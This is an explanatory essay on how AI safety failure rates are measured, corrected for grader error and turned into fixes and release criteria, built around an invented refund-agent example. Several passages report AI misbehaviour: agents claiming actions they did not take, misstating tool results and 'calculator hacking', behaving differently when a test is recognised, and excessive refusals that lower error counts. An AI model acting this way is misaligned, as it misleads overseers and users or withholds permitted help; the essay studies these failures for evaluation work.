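# From AI failure rates to engineering fixes and release criteria

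## What does a failure rate say about an AI model?

Safety evaluators test an AI system by running it on many inputs and counting how often something goes wrong. Most of the systems they test today are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from text to produce a reply one small piece at a time. Some are agents, which can also take actions such as looking up an order, changing a booking or paying out money. When evaluators find a fault, they usually report it as a failure rate, the share of runs in which a defined failure occurs for a stated system, set of inputs and settings. A run is one execution of the system on one input.

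Product developers have to act on a failure rate, but they are used to bug reports that list steps for making the program fail. A developer follows the steps to see the failure, changes the code, then follows them again to check that the failure has gone. A failure rate comes with no such steps, and getting from a rate to steps a developer can follow takes a good deal of engineering.

In an invented example, a shop's AI support agent handles 200,000 conversations a day and can issue refunds. Evaluators take a random sample of 4,000 past conversations and run the agent once on each, in a test copy of the shop's systems where no money moves. Human reviewers confirm that the agent issued 12 refunds that the shop's policy forbids. That is a failure rate of 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16% to 0.52%.

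### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, a process that *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

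pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose that at temperature 1 the agent's next token has a 99% chance of starting a refusal and a 1% chance of starting a refund payment. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so the chance of a payment falls to about 0.01%. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, so the chance rises to about 9%. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so one unlikely token can change the rest of the conversation.

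At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output every time, but on real servers it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending a Qwen model the same request, for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

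This happens because computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference can change which one scores higher. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at the same time.

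Engineers can remove this variation if they run the model themselves. With Thinking Machines Lab's modified software, which keeps the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The modified software was slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate speed test that the standard software finished in 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that making outputs repeatable slowed SGLang, a program for serving models, by about 34% on average, and that fixing the seed of the random draw makes runs repeatable above temperature 0 too. Companies that rent a model over the internet mostly lack these options. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude developers warns that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any non-default temperature, and that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. GPT-5 does not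 accept a temperature setting either, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

So a developer who replays one of the shop's twelve bad conversations may well see the agent correctly refuse the refund, and learn almost nothing about whether the fault is still there. Rates vary less from run to run than individual results do. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, three runs of GPT-5 on the same 43 software requirements each had a success rate close to 96%, although the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements. Three runs are a small sample, but this pattern is common in random processes.

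A perfectly repeatable model would still have a failure rate, because customers word their requests in many different ways and some of those wordings would lead to a forbidden refund. Repeatability would let developers study a failure for as long as they need once someone has found it.

### What a complete statement has to name

"The agent pays forbidden refunds 0.3% of the time" gives too little detail for anyone to check or repeat the measurement. Published advice can have the same problem. In an example of a good safety criterion, Anthropic's documentation on success criteria requires that a content filter flag less than 0.1% of outputs as toxic in 10,000 trials. This is much better than the bad example beside it, "safe outputs", but it still omits several details a reader would need. The table shows this criterion next to a completed version of the refund finding.

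| What to name | Anthropic's sample criterion | The refund finding, completed |
|---|---|---|
| System version and settings | not named | the current agent, with its model version, instructions, refund tool and sampling settings on record |
| Source of the inputs | not named | a random sample of the shop's past conversations |
| Unit | one output | one conversation |
| Definition of failure | whatever the filter flags as toxic | the agent pays a refund that policy forbids |
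| Grader | a content filter | human reviewers |
| Number of runs | 10,000 | 4,000 conversations, one run each |
| 95% confidence interval | not named | about 0.16% to 0.52% |

Version and settings come first because they change without anyone intending it. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 5 reasons at length before answering by default, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 had this turned off. A team that switches to the newer model without otherwise changing its requests therefore also turns on reasoning, and its old failure rate does not apply to the new system.

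A failure rate depends on the unit. The same twelve failures would make up more than 0.3% of refund requests, because many people who write to a shop want something other than a refund. A rate per user depends on how often each user writes, and a count per day depends on exposure, which is how often the system is used in conditions where the failure can occur.

Failures need to be defined carefully. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, likewise audits what an agent did separately from what it stated about policy. The shop's definition counts money paid, so the 0.3% excludes forbidden refunds that the agent only promised, though the customer may consider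 those failures too. A definition can also count a good result as a failure. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether a run counts as a failure. Graders make mistakes, but the confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample. Another 4,000 conversations might have produced 9 or 15 failures instead of 12, so the interval includes all the true rates that are reasonably consistent with 12. If the true rate were at the lower end of the interval, 0.16%, a test of this size would produce about 6 failures on average, and 12 or more only about one time in forty. If it were at the upper end, 0.52%, the test would produce about 21 on average, and 12 or fewer about one time in forty.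 Intervals built this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of tests.

This is called the Clopper-Pearson interval. The more familiar method extends the same margin above and below the measured rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against that method for test sets of fewer than a few hundred items, and it can be unreliable for much larger ones when failures are rare. For the refund agent it gives about 0.13% to 0.47%, and both ends are too low. With 2 failures instead of 12, the lower end would be below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate. The author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes an instruction to avoid such impossible values.

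Clopper-Pearson also has a weakness, because it assumes independent runs. Ten runs on each of 400 conversations also make 4,000 runs, but they sample far fewer customers, and runs on the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, cites a 2024 work by Miller where the correct margin of error for repeated items was more than three times the naive one. A complete statement therefore gives the number of different inputs as well as the number of runs.

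### The average and the single prompt

Even when fully stated, a failure rate is an average over conversations. A developer looking at one conversation wants its per-prompt failure probability, which is the chance that this fixed input produces the failure on a single run. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability and estimate it by running one input many times and taking the share of outputs that show the behaviour. The average failure rate is the mean of these probabilities over all inputs.

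Very different agents can share the same mean. Each row below describes an agent with a failure rate of 0.3%.

| How the failures are spread | Expected failures in 4,000 single runs | Expected failures if a conversation that failed runs 100 more times |
|---|---|---|
| Every conversation fails 0.3% of the time | 12 | 0.3 |
| 3% of conversations fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 12 | 10 |
| 0.3% of conversations fail every time, the rest never | 12 | 100 |

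Evaluators cannot tell these cases apart by running each conversation once, however many conversations they use. The last row is close to an ordinary bug, which a developer can reproduce at will. In the first row, developers have no particular conversation to repair.

Measurements so far point to something in between. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran four models three times on each of about 225 safety prompts. Nearly 82% of model-prompt pairs produced no failures, while several prompts failed in all three runs. Longer series of runs then found failures on prompts that had previously shown none, and most estimates settled only after 20 to 50 runs. This is a single-author preprint on small or older models. Its conclusion that testing with few runs underestimates risk is right for individual prompts, since a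 prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass three runs in a row about 86% of the time. It doesn't hold for the average over prompts, because running each prompt once gives an estimate that is noisy but not biased downwards.

Benchmarks for agents express the same distinction with two measures, pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds in 75% of runs, so its chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Its chance of at least one success in three is about 98%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep one that works. But if a shop's agent wrongly grants a refund, the customer already has the money, and correct decisions in other runs don't undo that. Pass^k is therefore the relevant measure for safety failures.

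Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers under written policies. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, they divide the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. They then average the result over tasks. With three successes in four runs, pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. For pass@k, they subtract from one the share of selections that contain only failures. Researchers still use both measures for customer-service agents. For example, *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) reports both for one to four runs.

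The 42% figure is correct only if every task has the same 75% chance of success. If three quarters of the tasks always succeeded and the rest never did, the model would succeed three times in a row on 75% of tasks. In tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o, a strong model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on retail tasks and completed about 25% of the tasks eight times in a row. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, it would have completed only about 2% of them eight times in a row, so its chance of success must have been far above average on some tasks and far below it on others.

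In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a direct measure of this, called outcome consistency. For a task with success rate p, it is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 when the task always ends the same way and 0 when success and failure are equally likely. They average it over tasks. The measure works well for agents that fail often but barely changes when failures are rare, so the agents in the table above would score about 0.988, 0.989 and 1. A team investigating a 0.3% failure rate learns more from rerunning the conversations that failed.

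### What developers need instead

The shop's developers can't work out from a 0.3% failure rate what caused the failures, what to change, how to test the change or when to stop making changes. The agent's instructions might omit an exception to the returns policy, the order database might supply a wrong delivery date, or the model might give in to customers who insist. Any of these could produce twelve forbidden refunds in 4,000 conversations, and each needs a different fix, perhaps by a different team. A $5 refund and a $5,000 refund also count the same, which is why Rabanser and colleagues score how often violations occur separately from their severity (how much harm each one does).

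The transcripts behind a failure rate are a better starting point than the rate itself. Anthropic advises teams to turn failures that users report into test cases, and considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start. Its example of a refund test checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the payment stayed within a limit and that the system shows the refund as processed. Anthropic also recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. If the tests covered only requests that should be refused, an agent could pass by refusing every refund. Tests built from ordinary conversations will also miss customers who try to cheat the agent.

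Because outputs vary, a conversation that fails 10% of the time will pass a single run nine times in ten, even if nothing has been fixed. A test case therefore has to specify a number of runs and a number of allowed failures, as well as the conversation and the correct answer. Both numbers depend on the acceptance criterion, which is the highest frequency of this failure that the people responsible for the shop will accept. They have to set it before testing. Until they do, the developers can't tell whether a failure rate of 0.3% is low enough for release or needs more work.

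## Can the measured rate be believed?

Evaluators can state a failure rate in full and still get it wrong. Most errors come from the grader or from the choice of what to count, and they can make the rate too high or too low. Developers may then spend weeks on failures that never happened, or release an agent whose failures nobody noticed. Finding these errors takes some arithmetic and a lot of reading, but it takes much less work before anyone starts changing the agent.

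### When the grader makes mistakes

Human reviewers identified the shop's 12 forbidden refunds. Reading thousands of conversations is slow, and AI companies increasingly use a language model as the grader, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. We can measure how well a grader works by its sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless runs it passes. Specificity equals one minus the false alarm rate.

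Suppose the shop tries a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity on the same 4,000 conversations. It flags about 11 of the 12 failures and 1% of the 3,988 harmless conversations, which is about 40. The total is about 51 flags, so the measured failure rate is 1.3%, more than four times the true rate. A developer who opens five flagged conversations can expect to find about one forbidden refund. Even a fairly accurate grader produces mostly false flags here, because harmless conversations outnumber failures by more than 300 to 1.

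If evaluators know both numbers, they can work backwards. The flagged rate is made up of real failures that the grader caught and harmless runs that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the shop this is (0.0127 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.0027 / 0.89, which brings the rate back to 0.3%. The formula works only if the grader does better than chance. If the grader flagged conversations at random, sensitivity and specificity would add up to 1 and the denominator would be zero.

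When failures are rare, though, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. The same flags would imply a true rate of 0.08% if the specificity were 98.8%, and 0.53% if it were 99.2%. To know the specificity to within 0.2 percentage points, reviewers would have to label about 9,500 harmless conversations, more than twice as many as the test contains. Even if the specificity were known exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would leave the corrected rate anywhere between zero and about 0.75%. Human review of all 4,000 conversations gave a much narrower interval, 0.16% to 0.52%.

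A better plan is to have people read all 51 conversations the grader flags. They discard the 40 or so false alarms and confirm about 11 failures, and dividing by the grader's sensitivity gives 11 / 0.9, or about 12. Specificity no longer affects the result. Evaluators still need the sensitivity, which they can measure by giving the grader transcripts of known failures. If it flags 18 out of 20, its sensitivity could be from about 68% to 99%, which puts the number of failures in the sample between 11 and 16. Most teams can accept that uncertainty, and reviewers read 51 conversations instead of 4,000.

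The shop can cut the reading further by using a few lines of code to set aside every conversation in which the agent issued no refund, since none of these can contain a forbidden one. Every hundred conversations set aside means one fewer false alarm on average.

The hypothetical grader is about as good as some real ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude, Anthropic's model, judges the safety of each conversation right after replying. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is also an automated grader, so the 78% is a sensitivity only if that classifier is right, and harm that both miss doesn't lower the figure.

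Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers who study how AI affects its users, recommends checking graders against human experts and reporting how often they agree. For rare failures, a single agreement figure is misleading. A grader that passed every conversation would catch no failures but still agree with the shop's reviewers 99.7% of the time. The grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would agree with them only 99.0% of the time. Evaluators should report sensitivity and specificity separately.

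Graders can also have consistent biases. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that a model used as a grader may favour long answers or models from its own developer, and may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. Such biases make the grader's sensitivity and specificity differ between systems, so the correction formula can't remove them from a comparison. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's models in 2025, one scenario involved attempts to get round a model's safety training. Claude matched OpenAI's o3 in that scenario only after the testers allowed for the automatic grader's errors. A team comparing an old agent with a new one should therefore check the grader's verdicts on both by hand.

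### Too few runs per prompt

Broadwater's three-run results come from one of two 2026 papers on the same method. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) gives the fuller account. The two papers share an author, four models and a set of calibration results, so they don't independently confirm each other.

The fuller paper uses 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and weapons. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B first answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, as in a typical benchmark. They then answered it 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o mini graded the answers. For all four models, fewer prompts had no failures in the longer series than in the three-answer test.

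A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 runs in a row. Passing every run therefore only rules out failure probabilities above some level, which depends on the number of runs.

Broadwater also argues that short tests make models look safer and more alike than they are. In the three-run test, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.989. Over 100 runs per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 7.8%. The number of runs can't explain most of this contrast. An answer scores 1 if it is safe, 0.5 if it doesn't explicitly refuse a harmful request, and 0 if it is harmful or incoherent. On this scale, the 100-run results average about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B. Three runs on the same prompts at the same temperature should give nearly the same averages, so something else must differ, perhaps how the three-run test combines the scores for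 each prompt. Short tests can also find many failures. In the companion paper, Broadwater found an average failure rate of 14.4% with only three runs per prompt.

The right number of runs per prompt depends on what evaluators want to learn. To estimate the shop's overall failure rate, they should run as many different conversations as they can afford, once each. To find out which kinds of request sometimes go wrong, they should repeat each of a smaller set 20 to 50 times. Broadwater puts the cost of testing one model on 225 prompts at about $0.06 with three runs each and $0.95 with fifty. Those prompts are single questions with short answers, and testing an agent that looks up orders over a long conversation would cost more.

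Temperature usually had little effect on the failure rate. In the calibration test, Gemma, the only model used, failed in 5.5% of runs at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. When Broadwater compared all four models with equal numbers of runs at each temperature, three of them barely changed between 0 and 0.8. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, improved from about 8% failures to about 3%. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were incoherent text. At that setting a model always chooses the most likely token, which can make it repeat itself. This might explain the result, though the paper doesn't test it. The companion paper describes failures as increasing with temperature under repeated sampling, but the four-model comparison doesn't support that as a general rule. Evaluators should test at the settings the product uses, and developers shouldn't rely on a lower temperature to fix a safety fault.

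### How the definition changes the count

The same answers can produce very different failure rates depending on how failure is defined. Broadwater applied three definitions to 9,000 answers from each of two models, all generated at temperature 0.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma's rate divided by GPT-OSS-20B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
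| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal of a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma does worse than GPT-OSS-20B in every row, but its rate ranges from two and a half to eleven times as high, depending on the definition used. Someone choosing between them needs to know which definition fits the product. For example, incoherent text is a nuisance in a shop's chat window but could be dangerous in instructions for taking medicine.

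The middle row depends on a strict rule. If a request has harmful intent, the grader must count any answer without an explicit refusal as a failure, even one that steers the user towards a safe alternative. A person would often call such an answer good. Broadwater checked 100 of the 72,620 graded answers by hand, doesn't claim that the grader matches human experts, and recommends a further check of answers near this boundary. OpenAI also made both the grader and GPT-OSS-20B, and Anthropic lists using a model to grade related models among the common problems with evaluations. The factor of eleven may be due as much to the grading rule as to the models.

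Evaluators can keep a separate label for each kind of failure and add up the labels only at the end. Developers can then recount under another definition of failure without running the test again. Anthropic likewise prefers several pass-or-fail judgements to one combined score.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

A test can be accurate and repeatable and still miss the harm that people care about. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) proposes borrowing two questions from the way scientists read each other's papers: what did the researchers actually measure, and which claims does that support?

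Refusal rates are a common example. Refusals are easy to count, and a model that refuses more harmful requests looks safer. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) instead defines the goal of an evaluation as finding out whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on refusals but fail people who need support. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's view that in a crisis "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate biology and cybersecurity requests but leave out operational details that could enable harm. The strict rule in Broadwater's test would count some of those answers as failures.

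Evaluators therefore need to count needless refusals as well as harmful compliance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the classifiers guarding the model will still block some harmless uses because the company wanted a wider safety margin. For the next version, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks in early testing. This drop could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the number of blocks alone can't show this.

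The shop's 0.3% has the same gap, because an agent that refused every refund would score 0%. The shop also needs to measure the share of eligible customers whom the agent refuses a refund. This second rate has a smaller denominator, so evaluators may have to collect extra conversations to measure it.

Tests built from single messages also miss harm that develops gradually. A model may handle the first message well but answer inappropriately by the fifth. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's guidance in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question sounds innocent, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic has another model play the user and react to each answer, and counts the whole conversation as a failure if any answer is inappropriate.

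If a conversation counts as failed when any answer in it fails, the measured failure rate depends on the conversation's length. If each answer had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, about 0.5% of five-answer conversations would fail and about 2% of twenty-answer ones. Evaluators should compare rates only between conversations of similar length.

Recorded conversations have a related weakness, because the customers in them were answering the original replies. If the agent now says something different, the customer's next message may make no sense. A customer who accepted the original refusal might have argued with a politer one. Simulated customers can respond to what the agent says, but Anthropic calls them imperfect and recommends checking them against real use.

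The number of test items matters too. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 different items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. These minimums are too small for a failure as rare as the shop's. At a true rate of 0.3%, a test with 100 conversations would find no failures about 74% of the time, and one with 1,000 would find none about 5% of the time. The size of a release test needs to be calculated from its acceptance criterion.

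Small design choices can also change the result. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that scores can change when the answer options are reordered or when open questions replace multiple-choice ones. A rate that changes a lot when someone rewords the test is a poor guide to what customers will experience. Even a stable rate may not carry over to real use. One researcher in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) doubts that results reveal much beyond the settings tested, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production.

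### When a score becomes a target

A measure that worked well can stop working once people try to improve their score on it, which is known as Goodhart's law. This happens because the score stands in for something harder to measure, and there are usually ways to raise the score without improving what it stands for. Those shortcuts matter little when nobody is trying to raise the score, but a team under pressure to raise it, or a training process that rewards it, will tend to find them.

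Refusing to answer is one such shortcut. In OpenAI's 2025 tests for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. They often avoided inaccurate statements this way, but OpenAI noted that so many refusals limited their usefulness, and that their accuracy was still low on the questions they did answer. A team that counted only false statements would have seen a very good result. OpenAI doesn't claim that Anthropic trained its models to do well on such a count, but the case shows that a model can lower the count by answering fewer questions.

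The shop's developers could make the same mistake without meaning to cheat. Asked to reduce forbidden refunds, they might instruct the agent to refuse when in doubt. The rate would fall, but more customers with valid claims would complain. They could also adjust the instructions until the agent handled all 12 bad conversations correctly, but it might do no better on the next 4,000. If they used a model as the grader, they might end up with an agent that adds a policy warning to every refund, because the grader tends to pass answers with warnings.

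Each of these shortcuts has a remedy. Tracking needless refusals alongside forbidden refunds shows whether an agent is reducing those refunds just by refusing more requests. A sample of conversations the developers haven't seen shows whether a fix works beyond the cases that prompted it. Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for a similar reason, since old test questions may have been in a model's training data. People should also keep reading some of the conversations that the grader passes, because the grader won't flag a shortcut that exploits its errors.

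### Checks before developers get the rate

Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends starting by defining the measurement before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement and reporting the uncertainty. The checks for the refund agent follow.

| Check | How the shop can do it |
|---|---|
| Are the reported failures real? | Two reviewers read all 12 conversations separately, with the refund policy at hand, and settle any disagreement |
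| How many failures did the grader miss? | Mix known forbidden refunds into the conversations and count how many the grader or the reviewers catch |
| Does the definition drive the result? | Recount with forbidden refunds that the agent promised but didn't pay |
| Is the agent refusing too much? | Measure how often it turns away customers who are owed a refund |
| Does it hold up in longer conversations? | Let simulated customers argue with it over several messages |
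| Did anyone tune the agent on these conversations? | If so, measure again on a fresh sample |

The first two checks can change the 0.3% rate itself, so they have to come before anyone acts on it. The others may take longer. Developers can start reading the 12 conversations in the meantime, as long as the evaluators tell them which checks are not yet done.

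## How many failures will users meet?

Once evaluators trust the 0.3%, the shop can calculate how many forbidden refunds to expect. The calculation uses two short formulas, each of which holds only under a condition that people easily forget. The shop also needs to know which customers will encounter the failures, and it can't learn that from the average.

### From a rate to a count

The expected number of failures is the volume of use multiplied by the failure rate:

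expected failures = volume × rate.

For the shop this is 200,000 × 0.003, or 600 forbidden refunds a day. Multiplying both ends of the rate's confidence interval by 200,000 gives a range of about 310 to 1,050 a day. The count also varies by chance from day to day, but much less. If the true rate is 0.3% and conversations fail independently, about 95% of days will have between 550 and 650 failures. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the size of the test. If the shop tested 16,000 conversations instead of 4,000 and found the same rate, the range would shrink to roughly 440 to 800.

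This formula works only if the tested conversations resemble the ones the agent will handle. A test made up entirely of refund disputes would give far too high a count for ordinary traffic. The units also have to match, so a rate per reply must be multiplied by the number of replies, not conversations. Failures don't have to be independent. If they come in bunches, some days will be much worse than others, but the long-run average will still be 600.

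Some failures are so severe that the shop will want to know the chance of seeing even one. A single run avoids a failure with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of at least one forbidden refund passes 50% after 231 conversations, which the shop handles in under two minutes. The formula is more useful for rarer failures. Suppose that once in a million conversations the agent gives one customer another customer's home address. The chance of this happening at least once is 18% on any day and 99.8% over a 30-day month. A test of 4,000 conversations would have a 0.4% chance of including at least one case.

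The condition here is that the runs are independent and all have the same p. When inputs differ, Jones and colleagues use a more general form, in which each input has its own per-prompt failure probability:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The simple formula with the average rate still gives the right answer for new conversations from different customers. It gives the wrong answer when the same customer tries the same request several times, because those runs share one failure probability, which may be far from the average.

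### Why the average misleads

The same 0.3% failure rate can come from failures spread evenly across requests or concentrated in a few, and the difference matters most to customers who ask more than once. In the table's concentrated case, 0.6% of conversations fail half the time and the rest never fail.

| | Every conversation fails 0.3% of the time | 0.6% of conversations fail half the time |
|---|---|---|
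| Forbidden refunds a day | 600 | 600 |
| Chance of a failure in three tries, averaged over all customers | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a failure in three tries, for a customer with an affected request | 0.9% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden refunds a day if affected requests become twice as common | 600 | 1,200 |

The 0.9% is 1 − 0.997³ and the 87.5% is 1 − 0.5³. Applying the average rate to a customer with an affected request would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 100. It would also slightly overestimate the share of all customers who meet a failure, because clustered failures fall repeatedly on the same people. Retries are likely, since a customer who is refused money has a reason to ask again. Some customers will learn to exploit the failures, and past traffic will then no longer predict how often they occur.

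Clustering also makes the failure rate depend on what customers ask about. If the affected requests were gift returns, for example, the shop's failures could double after Christmas with no change to the agent, and the shop could not have predicted the increase from October's failure rate.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that failures clustered strongly in a setting where they could check almost every input. They turned the names and numbers in nine school maths problems into variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem, and had three small models answer them. On a problem about a juggler, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. On a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from versions in which the ratio included a 1 for the water. The model treated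 the 1 as one cup and converted it into 16 teaspoons, although the problem asked for no conversion. On another problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from versions in which one number was 35, and the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

These are the most striking examples, and the method makes clusters look sharper than they would in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues had each model answer every question several times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong. Voting removes one-off slips and leaves the mistakes a model makes repeatedly. A shop's customer gets a single answer, so the shop would also see more scattered failures. Still, a developer who learns that most failures share one feature has something specific to investigate.

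### Forecasting the rate of a new model

The shop can measure its current agent on its own past conversations. Before it switches to a new model, it needs a forecast of how that model will behave with customers it hasn't met yet. OpenAI has tested a way to make such forecasts, called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

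1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Run an automated search through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
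5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation doesn't depend on guessing how a user would respond to it. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. The resulting rates are per reply, so the shop would have to multiply them by its number of replies.

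Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 Thinking graded the conversations for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about what a tool had returned. For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had improved the simulation after the model's release, so these weren't quite forecasts made in advance. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

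#### How well the forecasts did

The researchers first checked whether the simulation could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with a test that OpenAI already uses for release decisions. That test uses difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and it covers nine of the 20 categories. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

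The percentages stand for 12 and 7 out of only 13 cases, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 64% to 99.8% for the simulation and 25% to 81% for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult-prompt test's six errors concerned extremist content. The test had found no failures of this kind in any of the models, so it failed to predict any change in these cases, rather than predicting the wrong direction.

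The 92% also applies only to large changes, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* includes this condition in the article but not in its key points. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. A team deciding on a release can only go by the size of the forecast change. In the figures Williams and colleagues published, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them.

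The simulation also predicts the rates themselves, and most predictions were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the shop's forecast were 600 forbidden refunds a day, an error of that size would mean the true number was 400 or 900, while a factor of 5 would mean 120 or 3,000. The shop could plan around the smaller error, but the larger one might change whether it should release the agent.

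#### Where the forecasts failed

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The table compares this forecast with two others. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
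| Presenting as true what its reasoning says is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in false claims about tools almost exactly. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking 21-fold, predicting a fall when the rate actually tripled. For calculator hacking, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a much closer estimate.

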